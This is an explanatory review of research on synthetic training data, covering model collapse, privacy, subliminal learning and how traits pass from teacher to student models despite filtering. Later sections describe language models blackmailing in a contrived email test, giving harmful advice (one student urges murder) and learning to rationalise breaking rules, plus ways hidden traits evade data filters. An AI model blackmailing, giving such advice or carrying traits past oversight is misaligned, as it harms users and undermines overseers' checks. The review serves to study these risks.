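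Most synthetic data goes through far fewer generations than the data in these experiments, and a student trained only on synthetic data does not always collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyzes networks of models that learn from each other and finds that collapse depends on whether a model receives data, directly or through other models, from an unstable source. A student whose teacher learned only from stable sources avoids collapse, but it can still miss whatever its teacher failed to generate.

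Accumulation preserves rare cases by keeping the original records in the pool, so the student trains on those records directly. A developer who chose synthetic data to avoid the problems of real data then can't claim that it keeps private or unlicensed material out of the student's training.

### Verification and copying

Developers can also check synthetic samples and keep only the good ones. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset was much more useful than unverified synthetic data, and sometimes more useful than the full set of human-written data.

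Verification can make the loss of rare cases worse if the verifier relies on data that is too narrow. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) considers organizations that each hold a small, unrepresentative dataset and judge synthetic samples against it. A perfect verifier could stabilize repeated training, but a local one reduces the data's variety by discarding good samples that differ from its own dataset. A hospital that sees few children might throw out accurate synthetic records of childhood diseases. Even a verifier that is always right about individual samples, such as a program that checks arithmetic, can't restore a type of problem that the generator has stopped producing.

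The loss of variety can also lead to copying. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on 32,768 CIFAR-10 photographs, trained the next model only on its output, and repeated this many times. The early models made new images, but after several rounds they could only reproduce their training images. The average distance from each generated image to its nearest training image fell almost exponentially from one generation to the next.

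The number of training images stayed the same, but the images bunched into tight clusters, so each dataset held less information and was easier to memorize. The researchers estimated this information as entropy, using the distances between neighboring images. Across generations and dataset sizes, entropy correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of the distance from generated images to training images.

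Each later model copied the output of the model before it, so this copying does not by itself expose the original photographs. They could be exposed if the first generator had memorized them. In the chain that started with only 1,024 photographs, the models copied their training images starting with the first generation, so real photographs may well have been passed down through the chain.

Shi and colleagues slowed the decline by choosing training images that were as far apart as possible. When real photographs were available, this method tended to select them because the synthetic images had clustered together. On a set of face photographs, 65% of the images selected in the eighth round were real, compared with 12.5% for random selection.

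### Whether fading protects unusual people

Synthetic data might seem safer for people with unusual records, because most rare records may disappear over many generations, and a record that leaves no trace in the data can't expose anyone.

Losing rare cases does not reliably protect privacy, because the loss is a matter of chance. Suppose one patient in a register of 1,000 has a certain rare disease, and a generator that matches the register's frequencies exactly produces 1,000 synthetic records. There is a 37% chance that none of them includes the disease. If one does, anyone who knows that she has the disease can conclude that she was in the register, because no other patient's record could have been the source. This test has a true positive rate of 63% and a false positive rate of zero. A differential privacy guarantee would allow this only with a $\delta$ of at least 0.63, which is too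 large to give much protection.

There is also a 26% chance that her disease appears at least twice. If the generator repeats other details of her record, the student is more likely to memorize them.

Real generators blur their data more than this one, but they can still retain outliers. Stadler and colleagues could still detect some of the unusual hospital patients, and Imagen copied unusual images that appeared only once in its training set.

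Fading can therefore harm a rare group without protecting its members. A diagnostic model trained on the synthetic register might never learn to recognize the disease, while the patient still has a 63% chance of exposure. Differential privacy also tends to blur rare cases, but it protects every patient, including those whose records would otherwise have survived by chance.

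## Traits carried by data that never mentions them

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in April 2026) showed that a language model can acquire a trait from text that has no visible connection to it. A researcher can check a synthetic dataset for gender bias by counting the men and women in it, but counting can't reveal a trait of this kind. The paper is the most direct challenge to the assumption that nothing carries over without copying.

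### Owls in number sequences

The main experiment used OpenAI's model GPT-4.1. The researchers gave one copy, the teacher, a system prompt telling it that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that broke a strict format, which left only sequences such as 285, 574, 384. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy, the student, on these sequences without the owl prompt and asked for its favorite animal in many ways. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students named their teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. Students whose teacher had no favorite named that animal or tree 12% of the time.

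Those control students also trained on model-written numbers, so the training format alone can't explain the difference. The effect held for several animals and trees, and it also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step solutions to math problems.

Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, raised the objection in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* that the filter might have missed something. Cloud and colleagues had looked for leftover hints by reading many examples and by asking language models to classify the data, but neither method reliably found any. Cloud told the magazine that even the model that wrote the numbers couldn't pick out the ones associated with a trait better than chance.

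Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5. This is stronger evidence that the numbers didn't contain hints about owls that any model could detect, because such hints should have affected the Qwen student too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, or saved set of weights. The abstract of the *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, therefore limits the effect to models with the same "or behaviourally matched" base.

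Nobody can now repeat the main experiment exactly, because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning of those models. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated it on models that anyone can download. They confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5, found a weaker one in Google's Gemma 3 and saw almost none in Ministral. The effect also varied by trait. Qwen students named Trump in about 78% of answers after training on numbers from a teacher prompted to favor him, compared with 0.06% for control students. But students trained on numbers from teachers prompted to favor elephants, dogs or tigers were less likely than control students to name that animal.

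### A teacher that learned its trait from a corpus

The owl teacher got its preference from a prompt, but Cloud and colleagues also tested a teacher that learned its trait from data. They trained it on code with security holes. Such training can make a model broadly misaligned, so that it gives harmful or malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

This teacher solved math problems, and the researchers kept only solutions that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. Number sequences from a misaligned teacher had the same effect, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. One student told someone who had had enough of her husband that "the best solution is to murder him in his sleep," which Live Science used as the title of its article. The comparison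 with students of aligned teachers is close to the one that defines carry-over, because the pipelines differ mainly in what the teacher trained on.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, measured this kind of transfer in open models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, to make a teacher. A student that started from the original Llama then learned from this teacher on harmless requests covering many topics. Another language model screened the teacher's answers and removed any that looked misaligned. A judge model later counted the student's answers as misaligned if they were harmful but coherent. The rate was 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers. For the students, it depended on the requests and on how the teacher supervised the training:

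| Training method | Requests on many topics | Math problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Student writes, teacher scores each token | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Soft labels on the teacher's text | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The math column is the better evidence of hidden transfer. A screening model can overlook slightly bad advice about money or health, but a solution to an algebra problem has little room for such advice. Transfer was also much weaker in math, even though the math dataset was more than six times as large. In a separate test, the teacher wrote none of the text and only supplied soft labels for the correct solutions that came with the math dataset, and the students' rate was still 21.8%.

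These figures compare students with the original model, so the extra training alone could have caused some of the harm. That seems unlikely to explain much of it, because when Askin and colleagues used an aligned teacher on the same broad requests, even students that started out misaligned returned almost to the original model's rate.

Another experiment used different models to write the text and to supply the soft labels. One Qwen student trained on text from a model misaligned on sports summaries, with soft labels from a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring. Its misalignment averaged 51.7% across four kinds of request, almost the same as the 52.8% when the tutoring model also wrote the text. When the two models swapped roles, the average was 12.8%. The teacher's training determined which kinds of request the student misbehaved on, and the text mainly affected how much it misbehaved.

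### Why a small step moves the student toward the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. If the student and teacher start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher. The proof for squared error is only a few lines long.

Let $\theta$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta + d$ the teacher's weights after its own training, with $d$ small. Given an input $x$, the model produces a list of output numbers $f(x,\theta)$. The Jacobian $J$ is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's output is then approximately

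$$f(x,\theta+d) \approx f(x,\theta) + Jd$$

The student trains to reduce half the squared distance between its output and the teacher's:

$$L(\theta_S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f(x,\theta_S) - f(x,\theta+d)\rVert^2$$

At the start $\theta_S = \theta$, so the difference inside the norm is $-Jd$ and the gradient of the loss is $-J^\top Jd$. Training moves the weights against the gradient. With step size $\eta$, the student's change is

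$$\Delta = \eta\,J^\top J d$$

Its inner product with the teacher's change is

$$d^\top \Delta = \eta\,d^\top J^\top J d = \eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A positive inner product means the two changes point less than 90 degrees apart, so a small enough step brings the student closer to the teacher. The product is zero only if $Jd = 0$, which means that, to this approximation, the teacher's training didn't change its answer to $x$ and the student learns nothing from that answer.

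The derivation does not depend on what $x$ is. Number lists can carry the trait because a model uses many of the same weights to continue a list and to answer a question about animals. The teacher's training shifted those weights, which slightly changed its numbers. A student that learns to match those numbers shifts its own weights partly in the same direction. If the student and teacher start from different weights, the gap between them is too large for the linear approximation, and most of it is unrelated to the trait.

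Under the theorem, a student can move closer to the teacher overall while moving further from it on a particular trait. Take a model with two weights, and suppose the teacher's training changed them in the direction $d = (3, 1)$. For some unrelated input, let $J = (1, 2)$, so that $Jd = 5$. The student moves in the direction $(5, 10)$, whose inner product with $d$ is 25, as the formula requires. Now suppose a trait gets stronger as the first weight grows and weaker, at the same rate, as the second grows. The teacher's training strengthened the trait, since 3 is more than 1, but the student's step weakens it, since 10 is more than 5.

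That can't happen if the teacher took a single small step that directly strengthened the trait, because $d$ is then the direction in which the trait grows fastest. But real teachers and students take many steps. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular trait transfers or specify how much of it does, so the Qwen students that became less fond of elephants don't contradict it. It also doesn't rule out transfer between models with different starting weights, since it only shows that sharing them is sufficient for the effect.

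### Reading digits after training on noise

Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Unlike the student in Hinton's experiment, this one was trained without images of digits or probabilities for any digit.

Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher on real digits using only the ten digit outputs, but this also changed the three extra outputs because they depend on the same hidden layers. They then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student classified 55.3% of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for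 guessing, though individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

The experiment also shows how the theorem's effect can last beyond the first step. At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the student's update with the update that would have best improved its digit reading. The two pointed in slightly similar directions in 78% of steps, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, so they were almost perpendicular. The student learned to read digits from this small helpful component, repeated over the whole training run. When they removed it from the updates, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the three extra outputs about as well as before.

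In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) extend the algebra to this network and show that the number of extra outputs limits how many independent features of the teacher can reach the student. They also explain that noise works better than real pictures for training the student because it activates the hidden layers broadly, while pictures of one kind may activate few of the features needed for digits.

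### Divergence tokens

Researchers have tried to find out which parts of the text carry the signal in language models. An early proposal was token entanglement, in which raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of an unrelated token, such as "087". According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026), Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer continued without the entangled tokens.

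Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the effect to divergence tokens, the rare positions at which teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. For instance, an owl-loving teacher might predict 533 as the next number in a list where a cat-loving one would predict 534. Most of the transfer disappeared when the student's training ignored these positions, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026).

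Divergence tokens can be very hard to find without the teacher. van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers written by a Qwen model that preferred pandas from control numbers, and its AUC of 0.53 was barely better than guessing. Locating the signal in divergence tokens also doesn't explain why learning to write 533 should make a model prefer owls.

### Steering vectors

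Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an answer in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behavior in a particular way. They measured how the prompt "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations on average, and how training on numbers the teacher generated shifts the student's. The two shifts became more similar as training continued.

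The researchers then removed the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, which prevented nearly all of the transfer even with the prompt still in place. Adding the student's vector to an untrained model raised that model's preference for the trait. Undoing the student's shift along its vector removed more than half of the trait-related behavior, so the vector explains much of the effect but not all of it. The researchers found a similar pattern when the teacher had learned its preference through fine-tuning, the more relevant case for carry-over from a corpus.

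If this account is right, a prompt whose vector can't directly change a model's favorite animal shouldn't change it through training on the resulting numbers either. Across 16 animals in Qwen, the effects of adding the vector and of training on the numbers had a correlation of 0.75, and preferences for the four animals whose vectors did nothing (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) didn't transfer. The account would also explain why transfer needs a shared base model, since different models represent the same concept with different vectors. Adding a vector helped a model predict its own trait-influenced numbers much more reliably than another model's.

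However, Blank and colleagues saw no transfer when they updated all of a model's weights, or when they used plain gradient descent instead of an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. They usually trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small add-on. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that the effect peaks at an intermediate add-on size and depends heavily on the prompt. At one add-on size, a student trained under Qwen's default system prompt named wolves in 50% of answers under that prompt, but in only 13% with no system prompt. The original rate was about 9%.

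The title's claim is too strong. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced transfer in a small Pythia model by updating all of its weights with plain gradient descent. Their results also weaken the evidence from the animal correlation, because a similar correlation in their models was no longer detectable once they accounted for the strength of the teacher's preference.

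### Meaningless connections in the weights

Hadley and Gultepe asked what links a favorite animal to particular numbers. The link might be meaningful, for example if a model prompted to love cats writes more nines because cats have nine lives, or it might be an accident of the model's weights. They tested this by adding random noise to the weights and using the same noisy model as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful links and create new accidental ones. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, which supports the accidental explanation but doesn't show that accidental links are the only cause.

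Hadley and Gultepe disagree with Blank and colleagues about steering vectors. They found that the student learned to imitate the vector when they steered the teacher with it, but not when they prompted the teacher. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also failed to recover the vector from prompted teachers' data. The two teams may disagree because they looked for different vectors. Hadley and Gultepe took theirs from requests such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues measured how the cat prompt changes the model just before it writes numbers. A prompted teacher's student could learn Blank and colleagues' vector without imitating Hadley and Gultepe's.

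Hadley and Gultepe also suggest that accidental connections scramble meaning, so similar prompts, such as one about lions and one about tigers, need not produce similar numbers. Evidence on related traits suggests that this scrambling is only partial.

### Related traits, skills and pictures

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tested each student for all 30 traits in its teacher's category, such as 30 colors, rather than only for the teacher's own. A teacher prompted to love emerald raised the student's log-probability of "green" by more than that of "emerald". For 678 of 900 teachers across various settings, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. Traits in the same group, such as shades of green or cities in one region, tended to rise together. Similar traits also shifted the teacher's numbers in similar ways.

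The numbers can look meaningless to an outsider and still reflect how the model arranges its concepts. If emerald and green have similar vectors inside the model, even accidental connections between concepts and numbers may turn them into similar numbers. The student may then pick up traits related to the teacher's, so a test for the teacher's exact trait can miss much of what the student has learned.

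Skills can transfer too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model to count letters in lists of words. This model then served as the teacher, answering 11,000 ordinary instructions, from which they removed anything about counting letters or spelling. A student trained on those answers counted correctly 44.1% of the time, compared with 26.6% for a control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions. The two sets of answers differed only in whether the model that wrote them had trained on letter counting, so the gap of 17.5 percentage points is an unusually clean measurement of carry-over from a fine-tuning corpus. When LoRA was applied only to the attention layers of both teacher and student, the student's accuracy rose to 59.8%.

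The harder task was to predict the outputs of a small network with random weights, which no model could have encountered before. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn the task and then explained 92% of the variation in the outputs. A student trained on the teacher's soft labels for unrelated text, with all digits removed, explained 38%. A linear formula fitted to real examples of the task explained 27%, so the student had learned more than the linear trend. A student trained on sampled text explained none of the variation, though it learned the answer format of four whole numbers.

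These skills are hard to explain with the simplest steering-vector account. The best single vector the researchers found raised letter-counting accuracy to 48.8%, below the best student. It produced no correct answers for counts larger than those in training, while the student got 11.1% of those right. Dubiński and colleagues also found that deliberately planted behavior can partly pass to a student through unrelated data.

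Amjith and colleagues tested whether a trait learned from numbers affects pictures. Their students came from Qwen3-VL, which processes both text and images. After training only on number sequences, 53 of 56 students represented unrelated images as more similar to images of their teacher's favorite thing. The researchers then used students to interpret prompts for an image generator. Students with a favorite animal visibly changed the pictures. For example, when the teacher's favorite was cats, the share of pictures containing cats rose by 8.9 percentage points for the prompt "My favorite cute creature." Students with a favorite color or art style barely changed the pictures.

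They also prompted some teachers to hate cats. The students of these teachers named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. The students had apparently picked up the teachers' focus on cats, but not whether the teachers loved or hated them. This wasn't true of every trait. Students of a teacher that hated crimson named it as their favorite color 3% of the time, compared with 65% when the teacher loved it.

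### How much of the base model has to match

Tang and colleagues tested the shared-base condition more finely than earlier studies, using small models whose developers had varied the starting weights, the pretraining data or its order. In Pythia, 97% of students with the same base model as their teacher preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. When the base models differed in both starting weights and data order, 19% did. That is still more than chance would produce, but the typical gain among those students was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 35.3 for students that shared their teacher's base model.

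Transfer also occurred between models of different sizes and between two model families, so a shared base model is not necessary, though it makes a very large difference when the student trains on sampled numbers. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models tended to require enough training to damage the student's general language ability. When the student trained on soft labels for its own text, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. Soft labels include the teacher's probabilities for animal names, even where no animal appears in the text, and removing those names from the training target greatly reduced the transfer.

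The researchers also followed the effect through pretraining by using saved versions of each model as teachers and students. Early versions of Pythia could learn a strong preference but passed little of it on through numbers. Transfer rose sharply late in pretraining, at a point that varied between models. The abilities to transmit and acquire a preference developed separately, and some versions were better teachers than students. So a developer who tests a model on its own output and finds no transfer can't assume that the output will be harmless to a different student.

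In another experiment, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned teachers on documents that described bears as the animal people love most. When they moved that statement from the end of each document to the beginning, the teachers' preference for bears stayed about the same, but their students acquired much less of it. A teacher's training data can therefore affect what its students learn in ways that don't show in the teacher's own answers.

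### Random numbers without a teacher

Copying only the number frequencies in a teacher's data transmits part of the signal. Tang and colleagues generated new sequences in which each number appeared as often as in the teacher's data but had no connection to the numbers around it. These sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, another model family. Earlier studies of larger chat models shuffled the teacher's numbers and lost most of the effect. How much of the signal lies in the frequencies and how much in the order of the numbers seems to depend on the model.

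In the preliminary study *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (November 2026), Long and Paulo went further by using no teacher. They trained a student, the small model Llama 3.2 1B, on almost 20,000 lists of uniformly random numbers between 0 and 999. They then estimated how much learning each number would push that student toward naming elephants rather than other animals. Finally, they trained a fresh student on the same lists but masked 27% of the numbers, so that the student still saw them but didn't learn to predict them.

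The original model named elephants 17% of the time. Masking the numbers that steered the model most strongly away from elephants raised this to 80%, and masking those that steered it most strongly toward elephants reduced it to almost zero. Masking numbers at random left the rate at about 18% to 21%. The method worked for most of the 17 animals tested, though the rates for some rarely chosen animals rose only slightly and the rate for polar bears hardly changed.

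Information about elephants entered the random numbers only through Long and Paulo's choice of which numbers to mask, which they based on the student's own response to each number. A teacher that favors elephants may select numbers in a similar way when it writes some slightly more often than it otherwise would. The most effective numbers differed between models, even between models trained by the same recipe with different random seeds or data orders. A list that makes one model favor elephants may therefore have no effect on another.

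So the signal seems to depend mostly on the combination of data and student. Anyone auditing a synthetic dataset for hidden traits would then need to know which student will train on it, and may have to train that student first. When Long and Paulo scored the numbers with the untrained Llama instead of the trained student, masking those that pushed against elephants raised the rate only to about 25–28%.

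## Inherited behavior in real distillation and the limits of filtering

The claim of clean lineage relies on filtering to catch whatever the generator passes on by mistake. Most experiments on hidden traits test this with a trait the researchers planted, such as a love of owls, but developers also have to deal with traits that nobody designed. In June 2026, Josh Engels and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reported on three such traits in the company's model, Gemini. They call these traits hereditary, and found that filtering the fine-tuning data often did surprisingly little to remove them.

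### Three traits of Gemini

Gemini expresses negative emotion when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. Engels and Nanda had another model rate the intensity of this emotion from 0 to 10. Gemini also doubts that the year is 2026. To measure this, they used 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026 and counted how often the model expressed doubt about the date in its reasoning or answer. The third trait is blackmail in a contrived test that Anthropic devised, in which a model handling a company's email learns of an affair and can use it as leverage.

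To find out where the traits came from, the researchers compared Gemini's fine-tuning with that of OLMo 3, which doesn't show these traits. The two have different base models, training prompts and answers to those prompts, so the researchers varied each one separately. They took 10,000 random prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data and trained the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on four sets of answers to them. One set was OLMo's own, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three.

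The student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers still blackmailed and doubted the date, while the student trained on OLMo's answers did neither. Students of Kimi and GLM also tended to score high or low where their teachers did. All the students had the same base model and prompts, so the differences must have come from the answers.

By contrast, switching from Gemini's prompts to OLMo's reduced negative emotion, and it hardly mattered which model wrote the answers. The base model also had some effect, since Gemini's base model expressed more negative emotion than OLMo's after training on the same OLMo data.

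Engels and Nanda point out that OLMo probably doesn't blackmail because it isn't capable enough to notice the opportunity, which weakens the blackmail comparison. But the Gemini student trained on OLMo's answers noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students, and it was the least likely to blackmail when it did notice. A loss of ability therefore doesn't fully explain its better behavior.

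### Replacing answers and dropping prompts

The researchers then looked for the answers responsible. A judge model identified 734 prompts where Gemini's or OLMo's answer mentioned a date, and 540 where either answer involved roleplay. The student became confused about the date when trained on Gemini's answers to the date prompts and OLMo's answers to all the others, but not when the two models' answers were swapped. The researchers found the same pattern for blackmail with the roleplay prompts.

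Dropping those same prompts from the Gemini data, as a filter would, had almost no effect on either trait.

A simple weighted average shows how both results can be true. Suppose the student's behavior $b$ on a question about dates depends on two parts of its training data. The date prompts have weight $a$ and suggest the trait with strength $s$, and everything else has weight $1-a$ and suggests it with strength $r$:

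$$b = a s + (1-a) r$$

If $a = 0.8$, $s = 1$ and $r = 0.9$, then $b = 0.98$. Replacing the date answers with ones that lack the trait sets $s$ to 0, and $b$ falls to 0.18. If the developer drops the date prompts instead, the rest of the data gets all the weight, and $b$ falls only to 0.9. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the pattern. Replacing examples has a larger effect because it trains the student on a different behavior, whereas after dropping them the student generalizes to such questions from the remaining data.

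The evidence that roleplay causes the blackmail is weaker than the evidence that date prompts cause the date confusion. Only the date prompts affected date confusion more than the size of the set would predict, whereas almost every set of prompts tested affected blackmail. One set contained just 89 prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, that at least one of the models had refused to answer. Using Gemini's answers to those prompts, which made up less than 1% of the data, was enough to raise the blackmail rate. Engels and Nanda think Gemini blackmails because it is prone to roleplay. That may be right, but many other parts of Gemini's output also seem to pass on the tendency to blackmail.

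### Seven explanations

In the weighted average, filtering fails only if $r$ is high, meaning that answers with no visible sign of the trait still suggest it. Engels and Nanda considered seven explanations for why filtering fails. The table shows how each one fares for date confusion and blackmail:

| Possible explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Mild versions of the trait escape the filter, and the student generalizes from them | Fits the results |
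| Subliminal learning | Mostly against: the teacher and student had different starting weights |
| Fine-tuning teaches the student that it is Gemini, and it then behaves as it learned in pretraining that Gemini does | Against the simplest version: the three traits behave differently |
| The remaining answers still suggest the kind of assistant that would have the trait | Fits the results |
| The prompts don't cover the tested situation, so the student falls back on its pretraining | Against: with the same prompts, the result depended on the answers |
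| Certain prompts cause the trait whoever answers them | Against, for the same reason |
| Pretraining fixed the trait, and no fine-tuning data would change it | Against: training on OLMo's answers removed it |

That leaves the first and fourth explanations, and the experiments don't show which is right. When the researchers mixed Gemini's and OLMo's answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. They read this as mild evidence for the fourth explanation, since each additional Gemini answer would make a Gemini-like assistant slightly more plausible. But the rise would also be smooth if many answers contained a faint version of the trait.

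The evidence against subliminal learning is good but not conclusive, since Tang and colleagues found some transfer between models with different starting weights. Engels and Nanda also note that students doubted the date less often than their teachers but blackmailed more often, which would not happen if the students had simply copied their teachers' traits.

For negative emotion, they couldn't tell whether Gemini's own prompts don't specify how to react to criticism or whether some of them draw out frustrated answers that the student then imitates.

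### The same traits in open models

Few outsiders can fine-tune Gemini's base model. But *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) reports that Arthur Conmy has shown that negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship can all pass between open models through distillation. In each experiment, a teacher with one of these traits answered 20,000 prompts chosen to resemble OLMo's fine-tuning data. Conmy then trained a student from a different model family on the answers.

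For negative emotion, the teacher was Google's Gemma 3 27B and the student was the base version of Qwen3.5 9B. Conmy removed every example that a judge model rated 1 out of 10 or higher, about 1,000 examples. When he repeatedly told the student that it was wrong, its replies still averaged 0.68 out of 10, higher than those of a control student taught by Llama 3.1 70B. Combining several passes of the judge removed almost twice as many examples but lowered the average only to 0.63, a drop within the variation between training runs. Almost all the additional examples were borderline.

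An average of 0.68 is low, and most of it came from mild remarks that scored 1 or 2. Gemma itself was much more intense. Still, one student trained on filtered data wrote, "My mind is going around the drain."

Conmy also tested whether the student behaved like Gemma because it had learned to identify as Gemma. He removed all answers that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names. The student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but was just as negative, which is further evidence against the idea that a student picks up a teacher's traits by adopting its identity.

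For blackmail, the teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed nearly every time in a version of the test that gave it a goal to pursue. Its answers had no such effect on the Qwen base model, which blackmailed in at most 1% of runs. They did affect Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, a larger model already trained as an assistant:

| Nemotron's training data | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 4.7% |
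| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Gemma's answers, with 844 roleplay prompts dropped | 26.2% |
| Gemma's answers, with those 844 answered by Qwen3.5 9B instead | 8.7% |

This closely matches the result for Gemini. The 25.8% combines three training runs whose rates ranged from 21% to 31%, so the difference between the second and third rows isn't meaningful. The failure with Qwen shows that a teacher's trait doesn't transfer to every student, even when the teacher shows it almost every time. Conmy couldn't test date confusion because he found no teacher that showed it.

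### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning means arguing toward a conclusion one already prefers. *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, 2026) used a version of Qwen3.5 9B as the teacher. Earlier training had taught this version to favor gambles, and it sometimes rationalized its choices. The control teacher was the original Qwen3.5 9B.

Each teacher wrote out its reasoning and answers for three datasets. The first had dilemmas between a gamble and a guaranteed outcome, with either choice allowed. In the second, a rule required the guaranteed outcome. The third was 90% everyday tasks and 10% dilemmas with that rule. Koghuashvili trained one Qwen student on each of the six datasets and found that students of the gambling teacher could learn to rationalize breaking the rule. The trait also passed to Gemma 4 12B and to a Llama model that DeepSeek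 had distilled from R1, so the teacher and student don't need to share a base model.

The trait could transfer even through dilemmas in which either choice was allowed. A filter that searched those answers for broken rules would find none, but the student could still learn from them how to argue for the gamble. Such arguments are subtler than a violation but less hidden than a preference for owls in a list of numbers, so a filter that compared the reasoning with the control teacher's might well detect them. The main comparison had only one student per dataset, so some of the differences between datasets could be due to chance.

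### Does political censorship transfer?

The findings on political censorship appear to conflict. Conmy used Qwen3.5 9B as the teacher. It responds to many questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre and the treatment of the Uyghurs by refusing or by repeating claims from Chinese state media, and it denied about 44% of the documented facts in a set of test questions. Conmy trained the base version of Llama 3.2 3B on its answers to the usual 20,000 prompts, after removing the only four examples that a classifier flagged as sensitive in China. The student still denied about 35% of the facts, compared with about 1% for Llama without this training.

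CTGT, a company in San Francisco, reported the opposite result in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, July 2026). The company trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a heavily censored Chinese model, then asked both models 152 pairs of questions. Each pair matched a question that is sensitive in China with a similar one about another country, such as the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor in Soviet Ukraine. Four judge models from different American companies scored every answer for censorship from 0 to 100. On the 76 pairs about core political topics, the teacher's answers scored 45 points higher for the sensitive question than for the similar one, while the student's answers showed no such gap.

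CTGT has a commercial interest in this result. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone new research shows* describes it as a company that studies the inner workings of models for high-risk uses. CTGT's article on the study also promotes its finance models, which it compares with competitors on accuracy and cost. But CTGT published its questions, scoring rules and code, so others can check the work.

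The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Conmy | CTGT |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Qwen3.5 9B | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Student | Llama 3.2 3B, a base model | GPT-OSS-120B, already trained as an assistant |
| Training prompts | Many topics | Financial reasoning |
| Measure | Share of documented facts denied | Censorship score minus the score on a matched question |
| Teacher's result | about 44% | 45.5 points |
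| Student before training | about 1% | 0.4 points |
| Student after training | about 35% | −1.4 points |

Model family can't explain the disagreement, because in both cases the teacher and student came from different families. The difference in measures probably can't explain it either. Subtracting the score on a matched question could hide a general increase in the student's evasiveness, but CTGT's student also scored slightly lower than before on the sensitive questions alone (14.1, compared with 15.8).

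The prompts are a more likely cause. CTGT's training data contained no topics that are sensitive in China, and one commenter in the online discussion *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it* asked why anyone would expect censorship to transfer from such a narrow field. Conmy's data had almost nothing about China either, but his prompts covered many more topics. Early follow-up work suggests that answers about politics in general may have passed on the trait. Askin and colleagues likewise found that misalignment transferred much less through math problems than through requests on many topics.

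The students' starting points probably mattered too. GPT-OSS had already learned to answer questions about Tiananmen, and training on finance would do little to change those answers. A base model has no consistent way of answering such questions, so it may adopt that of the assistant it is trained to imitate. The untrained Llama is also a weak control for Conmy's result, because a model that hardly answers questions will seldom deny anything. A better control would be a Llama student trained on an honest model's answers to the same prompts.

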